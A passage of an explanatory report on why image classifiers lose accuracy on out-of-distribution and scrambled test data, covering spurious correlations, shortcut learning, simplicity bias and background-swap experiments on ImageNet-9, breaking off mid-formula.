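# Why image classifiers lose accuracy on out-of-distribution and deliberately scrambled test data

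## What test accuracy measures and how a correlation can fail

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "fire engine". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A good classifier labels about nine out of ten photographs correctly. It can do far worse when objects appear in unfamiliar surroundings or someone has altered the pixels, even if people still find the pictures easy to recognize. Much of the research on these failures is about which features of the picture the classifier used, and the usual accuracy figure does not show this.

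Researchers train a classifier on a large set of images, each labelled correctly. The network computes a probability for every label on the list, and a loss function converts these probabilities into a number that is small when the right label got a high probability. An optimisation program then goes through the whole set many times, shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) expresses the training objective as the average loss over the training images. That average does not depend on whether the network based the label "cow" on the animal or on the field behind it, and training often favours the field.

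Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The version of ImageNet that researchers use for classification has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep hidden (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, which have public labels. CIFAR-10 is much smaller. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and 10,000 of the images are for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

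The networks come in two main designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each early computation covers only a small neighbourhood, and a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. Every patch can influence every other from the first layer on. The transformer has to learn from data most of the spatial structure that is built into a convolutional network. Trained on ImageNet alone, the two designs now reach almost the same accuracy. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for its best transformer and 85.5% for the best convolutional network.

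CLIP differs from both in its training data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its caption have similar numerical codes. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its code with those of the class names and returns the class with the closest match. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images, and it was much more robust than ImageNet-trained classifiers of equal accuracy.

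### Why the usual test resembles the training data

Let P stand for the distribution of the training data, meaning whatever process produced those pictures and labels: the cameras, the places, the search queries, the people who did the labelling. Write f(x) for the label that classifier f returns for image x, and y for the correct label. Accuracy under P is then a probability:

Acc_P(f) = Pr( f(x) = y ), where (x, y) comes from P

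Researchers can't compute a classifier's accuracy on the distribution P exactly, because P could produce endless further images. They estimate it by holding back a sample of images and counting how many the classifier labels correctly. For a test set of 10,000 images, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) gives a 95% confidence interval of at most one percentage point either way. The estimate is sound if the test images come from P and nobody has tuned the classifier to them.

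Randomly splitting one pool of pictures gives training and test sets from the same distribution, and CIFAR-10 was made roughly this way. ImageNet meets this condition only approximately. An appendix to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* notes that all the validation images come from the photo site Flickr, but not all the training images do. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) also reports a shift between the two sets and identifies no effective remedy. An "in-distribution" ImageNet score therefore already measures accuracy under a mild shift.

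Test accuracy also depends on the labels used to score it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. On the images that do contain an ImageNet object, correcting the labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, from 72.54% to 77.64%. The accuracy of EVA-02, a transformer trained on ImageNet's own labels, barely changed, from 91.33% to 91.38%. Yet on 2,763 single-label images where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 gave the corrected answer only 35.58% of the time, against 46.11% for GPT-5.4. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the dataset's labelling habits, which raise accuracy only on ImageNet.

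### The cow on the beach

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". For another seaside picture, the service returned "mammal" but not "cow".

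A few photographs cannot establish why this happened, but the classifier probably relied on grass to recognise cows. Any property of an image that a classifier can use to predict the label is a cue, such as outline, texture, colour or background. Grass is a cue for "cow" because most photographs of cows have grass in them. This link is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct, since a cow away from grass is still a cow. Cows do live on grass, so the correlation is not an accident or a sampling error, even though it is called "spurious".

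Now let Q be the distribution that the test images come from. The difference between P and Q is the distribution shift, and accuracy under Q has the same form as before:

Acc_Q(f) = Pr( f(x) = y ), where (x, y) comes from Q

If Q contains more beaches than P, a classifier that uses grass will score lower under Q, even though the classifier itself has not changed. A shortcut is a decision rule of this kind, which works on data like the training data but fails when its cue no longer correlates with the label.

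A test on pictures drawn from P cannot expose a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the toy problem of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so a high score doesn't show which one the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and label, their small network fell to random guessing, which showed that it had been using position. The cues available depend on the network as well as on the pictures. The paper adds that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because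 its design makes position hard to use.

### Three ways to change the test

Some shifts are unplanned. When a hospital buys a different scanner, or a biologist moves a wildlife camera to the next valley, Q differs from P in everything that changed along with the scanner or the location. Tests on these shifts are the closest to practice and the hardest to interpret, because background, lighting, distance and the mix of objects may all have changed together.

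With a fixed alteration, the experimenter picks one recipe, such as adding noise or cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them, and applies it to every test image without reference to any classifier. If c is the recipe, the score is Pr( f(c(x)) = y ), and Q is P with c applied to its images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, average such scores over many recipes. The recipe is fixed, but the exact pixel changes need not be. Their fog, for instance, is generated randomly for each picture. Every classifier can be tested on the same altered images, so the experimenter can compare classifiers directly, and knows what the alteration removed.

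The remaining kind of test involves a search. For each image x, the tester names a set S(x) of permitted versions, for example all those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a tiny amount. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this set as the definition of what the attacker may do. The classifier gets credit for an image only if it is right on every permitted version:

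Acc_worst(f) = Pr( f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x) ), where (x, y) comes from P

*RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for such tests, calls this robust accuracy. Testers usually cannot check every member of S(x), so they run a search program called an attack and count the images on which it finds no failure. A better attack might find more failures, so the resulting figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Other methods prove a lower bound, but it is often well below the true value.

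Worst-case accuracy depends on whether the perturbation is chosen once for all images or separately for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as the lowest accuracy that any one small perturbation produces, which, read literally, means the same perturbation for all images. Suppose one perturbation fools a classifier on half the test images and another fools it on the other half. Worst-case accuracy is 50% if all images must share a perturbation, but zero if each image can have a different one. The formula above and most published robust accuracies use a separate worst case for each image.

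A classifier's worst-case accuracy can be far below its average accuracy. If each image has a million permitted versions and the classifier fails on one of them, its average accuracy over random permitted versions is 99.9999% and its robust accuracy is zero. A low robust accuracy therefore does not show that a classifier does badly on noisy or blurred pictures in general. Searching for the worst case also makes the result specific to one model, because images that fool one classifier may not fool another. Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as tests on "model-specific worst-case" data.

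People sometimes use "adversarially scrambled" loosely for both fixed alterations of test images and alterations found by searching against a model, so this report uses separate terms from here on. Scrambling means a deliberate alteration that destroys a chosen cue or makes it indicate the wrong label. Shuffling the squares of a picture is an example, and it requires no search. A corruption is a fixed degradation such as noise, blur or fog. An adversarial perturbation is a small change found by searching for a failure of one particular classifier, and it usually leaves the picture looking untouched.

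### How accuracy depends on agreement

Take a classifier that has to separate cows from camels. The background agrees with the label when a cow stands on grass or a camel on sand, and conflicts with it when they trade places. Let r be the share of test images in which cue and label agree. Every image belongs to one group or the other, so overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = r × (accuracy when they agree) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when they conflict)

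Suppose the classifier gets 99% of the agreeing images and 40% of the conflicting ones right, while a second classifier that ignores the background gets 90% of each right.

| Share of images that agree (r) | Classifier that uses the background | Classifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 96.05% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 90% |
| 0 | 40% | 90% |

At r = 0.95, which represents the in-distribution test, the classifier that uses the background scores six points higher than the other, so anyone choosing between them on that test would pick it. Their scores are equal when r is about 0.85. At r = 0.5, the classifier that uses the background scores 26.55 points lower than it did at r = 0.95. The drop comes entirely from the changed mix of images, since the classifier is the same and no individual image has become harder.

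The calculation assumes that the two accuracies, 99% and 40%, stay fixed as r changes. This assumption often fails in real shifts. Beach photographs may also show cows from further away, in harsher light or partly behind a boat, which would lower the 40%. Some pictures show neither grass nor sand, so the formula needs a third term to cover them.

The assumption is useful even where it fails, because it limits how much a change in r can explain. With the inner accuracies fixed, the first classifier can never score below 40%. If it scored 60% on a test with r = 0.5, the change in r would explain the fall from 96.05% to 69.5%, and the other 9.5 points would need a different cause. Calculating this for a real classifier requires knowing which images agree and which conflict, and measuring accuracy on each group separately. Ye and colleagues formalise this by grouping images by both label and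 cue, which here gives cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on grass and camel on sand. The lowest accuracy on any of these groups, called worst-group accuracy, does not depend on how many images of each kind the test contains.

### What makes an out-of-distribution test a good one

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for an out-of-distribution test. First, there must be a clear distribution shift between the training and test images, whether or not people can see it. One way to check is to see whether a second classifier can learn to tell the training images from the test images. Second, the test must have a well-defined intended answer. Training on photographs and testing on white noise would be a clear shift, but no label for the noise is correct. Third, most current models should struggle with the test.

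Measuring accuracy requires each test image to have an intended answer. This distinguishes the subject from the similarly named "OOD detection", in which the test images belong to none of the classes and the program's task is to recognize that. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 such images from ImageNet's own validation set, including one of a Denison barb, a small fish, that the original annotators had labelled "electric ray". Accuracy as defined above has no meaning for these images, because every label on the list is wrong.

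Even a test set that seems sound can have doubtful labels. Volkov and colleagues looked only at images to which two large models gave the same label. On ImageNet images with corrected labels, the shared label was wrong 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs drawn from ImageNet classes that earlier classifiers consistently got wrong, it contradicted the official label 14.80% of the time. They attribute the difference to labelling errors in ImageNet-A. This assumes that the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on hard photographs than on ordinary ones, which seems generous. Still, bad labels surely account for some of the apparent loss of accuracy on such sets.

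Choosing tests that are hard for current models is a sensible use of limited effort. But because researchers keep the tests that classifiers fail and drop those they pass, the published collection of out-of-distribution tests is not a random sample of the shifts a classifier will meet. The collection also dates quickly, since a test that was hard for the networks of 2019 may be easy for those of 2026.

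## How training selects cues that later fail

A cue causes trouble on a new test only if training selected it, and a classifier can reach a low training loss with many cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe the possible decision rules as nested sets. The largest set contains every rule that turns an image into a label, including useless ones. In the stars and moons example, "answer star if the picture has a white pixel" is useless because the moons are white too. The next set contains only the rules that fit the training images. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fail on new images from the same distribution. The rules that also pass an in-distribution test form a smaller set, which still includes location, the number of white pixels, and shape. Only shape, the intended rule, keeps working when the objects move or change size.

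Even an out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts whose cues it changes. Random object sizes would expose a network that counts white pixels, but a network that uses location would still pass as long as the stars stayed in their usual corners. The network whose accuracy fell to chance in the star-and-moon experiment could easily use location because it had three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer.

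Geirhos and colleagues say a shortcut requires two things. The data must offer an opportunity, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass. The learning must also be discriminative, meaning that training rewards any cue that separates the classes, whether or not the network learns a cow's other properties. If skin texture separates cats from elephants, also learning the outline barely helps the network. Generative classifiers instead model what the images of each class look like. Which shortcut a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that come from its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method.

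### One pixel is enough

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) suggest in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that perhaps the simplest explanation for models' lack of robustness is that "there is no reason for them to be robust". Many features of natural images correlate with the label, and using them improves accuracy on similar images, whether or not the correlations would hold with a different camera or in different weather.

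In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) altered MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added one pixel at the left border of each training image, and its position encoded the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no training errors. On test images without the extra pixel it got 73.8% wrong, although the digits were just as legible. Random guessing would get 90% wrong, so the network had learned only a little about the digits.

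The loss function helps to explain this. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − q. Once the pixel alone brings q to 0.999, this gradient is a thousandth of its largest possible value, too small for training to do almost anything to develop a second cue. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this explanation with a loss that penalises the network for leaving any information about the class unused. For a network of a special reversible design, the new loss cut the error on test images without the pixel from 57.09% to 34.73%, so the original loss was evidently part of the cause.

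The effect also occurs with photographs. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour throughout each class. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 15.56% accuracy on normal test images, against 94.01% after normal training. A small vision transformer fell from 87.46% to 18.21%. When Wu and colleagues applied the pixel changes to images of other classes, the ResNet predicted the pixel's class 72.43% of the time. A network trained on normal images classified 99.52% of the altered ones correctly, so the objects were still recognisable, but the ResNet had learned the pixel because it was easier to learn.

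Yin and colleagues describe the MNIST case as one where Occam's razor can fail, since the simplest explanation of the training data is wrong on other data. The case is extreme because the planted pixel always predicts the label correctly in training. Grass is a less reliable cue for cows, since any large collection of images includes a few cows on sand. A classifier that used only shape could label those correctly too, so it is less obvious why a classifier would give the background any weight.

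### Geometric skew

By 2020, there were two common explanations for why classifiers use spurious cues, such as an image's background. If shape is an imperfect cue, the background adds information, and the most accurate classifier uses both. If the background is simpler than shape, training may find it sooner. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) built tasks that rule out both explanations. Classifiers still used the spurious cue in these tasks, even though it was sometimes wrong, while the reliable cue always gave the right label and could be used with a linear boundary.

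A linear classifier with two cues and some invented numbers shows how this happens. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Shape, s, always has the same sign as y, and background, b, is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier computes

score = w₁s + w₂b

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. Its margin on an image is y × score, which is positive when the answer is right. If gradient descent runs forever on such data, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution. This is the smallest pair of weights, measured by √(w₁² + w₂²), that gives every training image a margin of at least 1.

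Suppose s is always exactly +1 or −1. Images whose background agrees with the label then require w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and conflicting images require w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the background gets no weight even if 99% of cows stand on grass.

Real shapes vary in clarity, however. Most cows in the collection stand on grass, so the hardest cows, half hidden or far away, will mostly be on grass too. Let the strength of the shape cue, y × s, be 0.2 for the least clear agreeing image and 1 for the least clear conflicting image. The requirements become

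0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1

Using shape alone would take w₁ = 5. The pair w₁ = 1.67 and w₂ = 0.67 also satisfies both requirements, and its size is only 1.8, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It labels every training image correctly. But the unclear cow, which scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1 on grass, scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 on sand, so the classifier labels it a camel. It also mislabels every other conflicting image with a shape strength below 0.4, although shape alone would have given the right answer.

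Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. It depends on larger groups of images needing larger weights, which they observed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not prove why this happens, but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder images. Let R be the size of the weights needed to classify the conflicting images by reliable cues alone, divided by the size needed for all images. For a spurious cue of +1 or −1 they prove, for tasks of this easy kind, that

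1 − 2√R ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/R − 1

In the example, R is 1/5, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight of 0.67 lies between them. As conflicting images become rarer, R approaches 0 and the lower bound rises toward 1. As the correlation disappears, R approaches 1 and the upper bound falls toward 0.

### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, a classifier can put weight on the background because real training stops after a finite time. We return to the case where s is always +1 or −1, and assume that the background agrees with the label in a fraction p = 0.9 of images. Following Nagarajan and colleagues, we use the loss e^(−margin) for each image, which behaves much like cross-entropy here.

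At the start both weights are zero and all images have equal influence. The first step pushes w₁ in proportion to 1 and w₂ in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or 2p − 1 in general. The classifier has now absorbed most of the correlation. As the margins grow, the losses and gradients shrink, so later training corrects this first step very slowly. For infinitely small steps the weights at training time t are

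w₁ = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w₂ = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

| Training time t | Shape weight w₁ | Background weight w₂ | w₂ / w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight never falls and levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 here, while the shape weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. The last column also gives the threshold of shape strength below which the classifier mislabels an image on the wrong background. Training ten thousand times longer, from t = 100 to t = 1,000,000, lowers this threshold only from 0.26 to 0.08.

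To test the effect of statistical skew on neural networks without geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images. They added a cue that agreed with the label to one copy and a cue that conflicted with it to the other, then repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the conflicting one by ten to one. Repetition leaves the hardest images in each group unchanged, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the added cue, for both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

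For linear classifiers on such easy tasks, removing both skews prevents the failure. Deep networks can fail in other ways. In one experiment with cats and dogs, most training pictures had a blue tint and a few had a green tint, but tint and label were uncorrelated. A ResNet lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test pictures were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the loss to a correlation that people would not see, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. If they are right, looking at a dataset is a poor way to rule out spurious correlations.

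### Predictive cues and available cues

Neither skew explains why a network relies on one cue rather than another that predicts the label equally well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that the earlier work often mixed together. Predictivity is how often a cue by itself gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They generated data with two cues, adjusted the properties independently, and compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. Shortcut bias is how much more the network relies on the more available cue than the optimal classifier does.

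Networks could rely more on a less predictive cue than on the core cue if the less predictive cue was available enough. When Hermann and colleagues made the core cue 90% predictive and amplified an 85% predictive cue to 64 times the core cue's scale, networks showed a clear bias toward the amplified cue. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear ones. Switching to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and are standard in image classifiers, was enough to create the bias in a network with one hidden layer.

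They also derived a formula for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, in which the cue with the larger product aμ has more influence. Here a is the cue's amplification, and μ increases with its predictivity. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive cue would have more influence if its amplification were more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation uses several approximations and shows the direction of the bias but little about its size.

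Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear networks, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues found that linear classifiers did use the spurious cue. These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Nagarajan and colleagues counted any use of the spurious cue as a failure, because the other cue predicted the label perfectly. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, both cues were imperfect, so even the optimal classifier could use both, and only reliance beyond the optimal classifier's counted as bias.

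In images, size is one source of availability. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. This may help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds with land or water scenes, removing patches of the background improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

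### Simplicity bias

A cue can also be more available because the rule for using it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a rule's simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands.

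Shah and colleagues trained networks on one simple cue and up to 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, breaking its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex cues together had no effect. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

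In an image version of the experiment, each input had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and zeros were paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Surprisingly, the networks still used only the simple cue when Shah and colleagues made it correct just 95% of the time and kept the complex cues perfect. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on new data, when 100% was possible. They had fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions to the simple cue, which would leave little loss to drive further learning. Searching over learning rates and other training settings did not help.

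These datasets are artificial, and the result is more extreme than anything known for ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such data because they had no rigorous general definition of a "feature", the field's word for a cue, and needed cues that were easy to define. For example, there is no agreed way to count the linear pieces in a cue such as a cow's outline.

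### What the theory of 2026 adds

Shah and colleagues' proof, for a network with one hidden layer, assumed that both cues predict the label perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a similar result for an imperfect spurious cue. The correct label in their data depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, are equal, so neither input predicts the label by itself. The spurious cue is a third input, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples. The other inputs are noise.

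The network has two layers and trains by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step on a small random batch of data. At first the network's reliance on both cues grows exponentially, but the third input has a large head start and soon determines nearly every answer. Most examples then have large margins and small gradients, which further slows the learning of the correct rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cues agree and zero on examples where they conflict. This holds even after the network has trained long enough that it would have learned the correct rule if the third input were uninformative.

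The proof requires the fraction of conflicting examples, λ, to approach zero as the number of inputs grows. If λ stays constant, the network may still learn the correct rule. In simulations with enough conflicting examples, some units began to learn it after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both conflicting and non-conflicting examples correctly, although other units kept the spurious cue. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the correct rule then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Adding a few more conflicting examples, such as photos of cows on sand, could therefore greatly shorten training.

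*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different method. It proves that very wide networks trained on data from a simple statistical model learn the spurious cue faster than the reliable one early in training, if the relative strength of the cues meets a certain condition. Like the proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar, this one concerns simple mathematical models and does not establish how large networks learn from photographs.

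The amount of data matters as well. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more conditional answer. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits per image for its imperfect predictions, so its total cost for N images is

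L + N × D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule has L = 100 and D = 0.3, while a shape rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0. For n images, the colour rule has the lower total, L + nD, until n reaches 3,000. If colour predicted the labels better, with D = 0.1, the shape rule would have the lower total only beyond 9,000 images.

More data can also make a classifier less robust. A third rule might identify the place where each picture was taken and use what is typical there. This rule takes long to describe but predicts the training labels best, so training selects it once there is enough data, and it then fails in a new place. Marty and colleagues tested networks on MNIST digits with added colours and watermarks. As the data grew, the networks switched from colour to shape and, in a separate set-up, from shape to watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation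 of 0.976.

The agreement is strong, but it is partly built into the method, because Marty and colleagues estimate L from how quickly a network learns the rule. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate cues, while real networks mix cues and shift gradually from one rule to another. Still, the watermark result shows that spurious cues, though often simple, can also be complicated. When a spurious cue is complicated, simplicity bias delays the network's reliance on it.

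### Who decides which rule is intended

All of this assumes that some cues are the right ones, and a sceptic can object that the training data do not determine which. If every star is at the top right or bottom left, location defines "star" as well as shape does, and a network that uses location has made no mistake. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a network cannot infer it from the training data. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites work by D'Amour and colleagues showing the same problem across many areas of machine learning, where models with equal training performance behave differently in use.

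When cues are perfectly correlated, the objection is correct and the choice between them has to come from outside the data, but it need not be arbitrary. Nagarajan and colleagues start from the set of distributions on which the classifier should work, and find the rule with the lowest error on the worst of them. The cues that this rule uses are the reliable ones. People still choose the set, but once they have, the reliable cues can be calculated. If the classifier has to recognise cows on beaches, for example, grass is not a reliable cue.

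The objection is much weaker for imperfectly correlated cues, because the training data contain evidence against the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias by comparing a network with the best possible classifier for the same distribution, which doesn't require deciding what makes something a cow. Shah and colleagues' networks that used the 95% cue lost five points of accuracy on data just like their training data, which is an error by the standard of the training task itself.

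Some definitions of a shortcut don't separate errors caused by a broken correlation from other errors. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that if a task has a core cue and a classifier's accuracy is above zero but below 100%, some shortcut cue must exist. Under that definition, almost every classifier has a shortcut, including one that fails only because a photograph is too dark. To attribute a loss of accuracy to a broken correlation between a particular cue and the label, an experimenter has to change that cue, leave the object unchanged, and measure how far accuracy falls.

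## Backgrounds that no longer match the object

Backgrounds suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this with ImageNet in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They merged 370 of its classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They merged the classes because too few images in each original class had a bounding box, a rectangle that annotators drew around the object. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class.

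Xiao and colleagues used a standard program to trace the outline of each object, then pasted the object onto the background of another image. They first covered the object in that other image with copies of a strip of the surrounding scene. In the random-class version, the background comes from any of the nine classes, so it carries no information about the label. In the next-class version, the background for each class always comes from one particular wrong class, so all dogs might appear in scenes from bird photographs. In the same-class version, a dog gets the background of another dog picture.

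The same-class version is the control. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background around the object, and these could lower accuracy even if the classifier ignored backgrounds. Same-class and random-class images both have these flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

The same-class control showed that two ResNet-50 networks differed in how much they depended on backgrounds. One had trained on all of ImageNet and the other on a nine-class set about four times as large as ImageNet-9. Both got about 96% of the unaltered test images and about 76% of the random-class images right. On same-class images, however, the ImageNet-trained network got 82.3% right and the other 89.9%, so changing the background's class lowered their accuracy by 6.0 and 14.3 points, respectively. Across several network designs, the loss was 6–14 points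 for ImageNet-trained networks and 13–22 points for those trained on the larger nine-class set.

Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet-trained networks depend less on backgrounds. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, and the amount of training data made almost no difference. The control may be part of the explanation, because a gull in a woodpecker's forest counts as "same-class" even though a network that learned gulls as a separate class may already have lost a useful cue.

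### What networks learn from backgrounds alone

Xiao and colleagues also trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several versions of ImageNet-9 and tested every network on all of them. In the background-only images, a strip of the scene covers the object. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 11%.

| Training images | Unaltered | Same-class background | Random-class background | Next-class background | Background only |
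|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Same-class background | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Random-class background | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Background only | 49.1 | 45.8 | 17.1 | 11.5 | 50.3 |

The network in the last row got 49.1% of the unaltered images right, although it was trained without the objects. Removing the objects in other ways also gave roughly 40–50%. The scenery doesn't account for all of this accuracy, because the covered rectangle still reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black got about 23% of the background-only images right, probably by using the rectangle's size.

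Training on random-class backgrounds raised accuracy by 18 points on random-class images and 22 points on next-class images, but lowered it by 12.7 points on unaltered images. Most of that drop came from training on cut-outs, because a network trained on same-class backgrounds, which kept the link between background and label, still lost 10.9 points on unaltered images. Losing the background cue accounted for less than two points.

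The network trained on unaltered images classified about 35% of the test images correctly in their original form but wrongly with a random-class background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it needed the background for these images. This overstates the dependence, because pasting alone causes some of the errors. Compared with unaltered images, the network's accuracy was 32 points lower with random-class backgrounds, but it was also 12 points lower with same-class backgrounds.

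The most harmful backgrounds do much more damage than random ones. For a ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, based on a separate search for each object, and the same network still classified 75.6% of the images with random-class backgrounds correctly. A single insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects.

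More accurate ImageNet networks were better at recognising the class from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background changed. So progress on ImageNet up to 2020 did not come only from relying more on backgrounds.

### Measuring the distance between object and background

A random background can be nearly right for an object or completely wrong. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) introduced ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark that varies the degree of mismatch between object and background. It has 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes and 1,137 scenes in which an inpainting program replaced the original object with plausible scenery. The main experiments used 953,862 combinations of these objects with 260 of the scenes.

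The measure of distance comes from the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of numbers, or vector, for each class. The network scores a class by comparing this vector with its code for the image, so similar classes tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. For two classes i and j with vectors uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is

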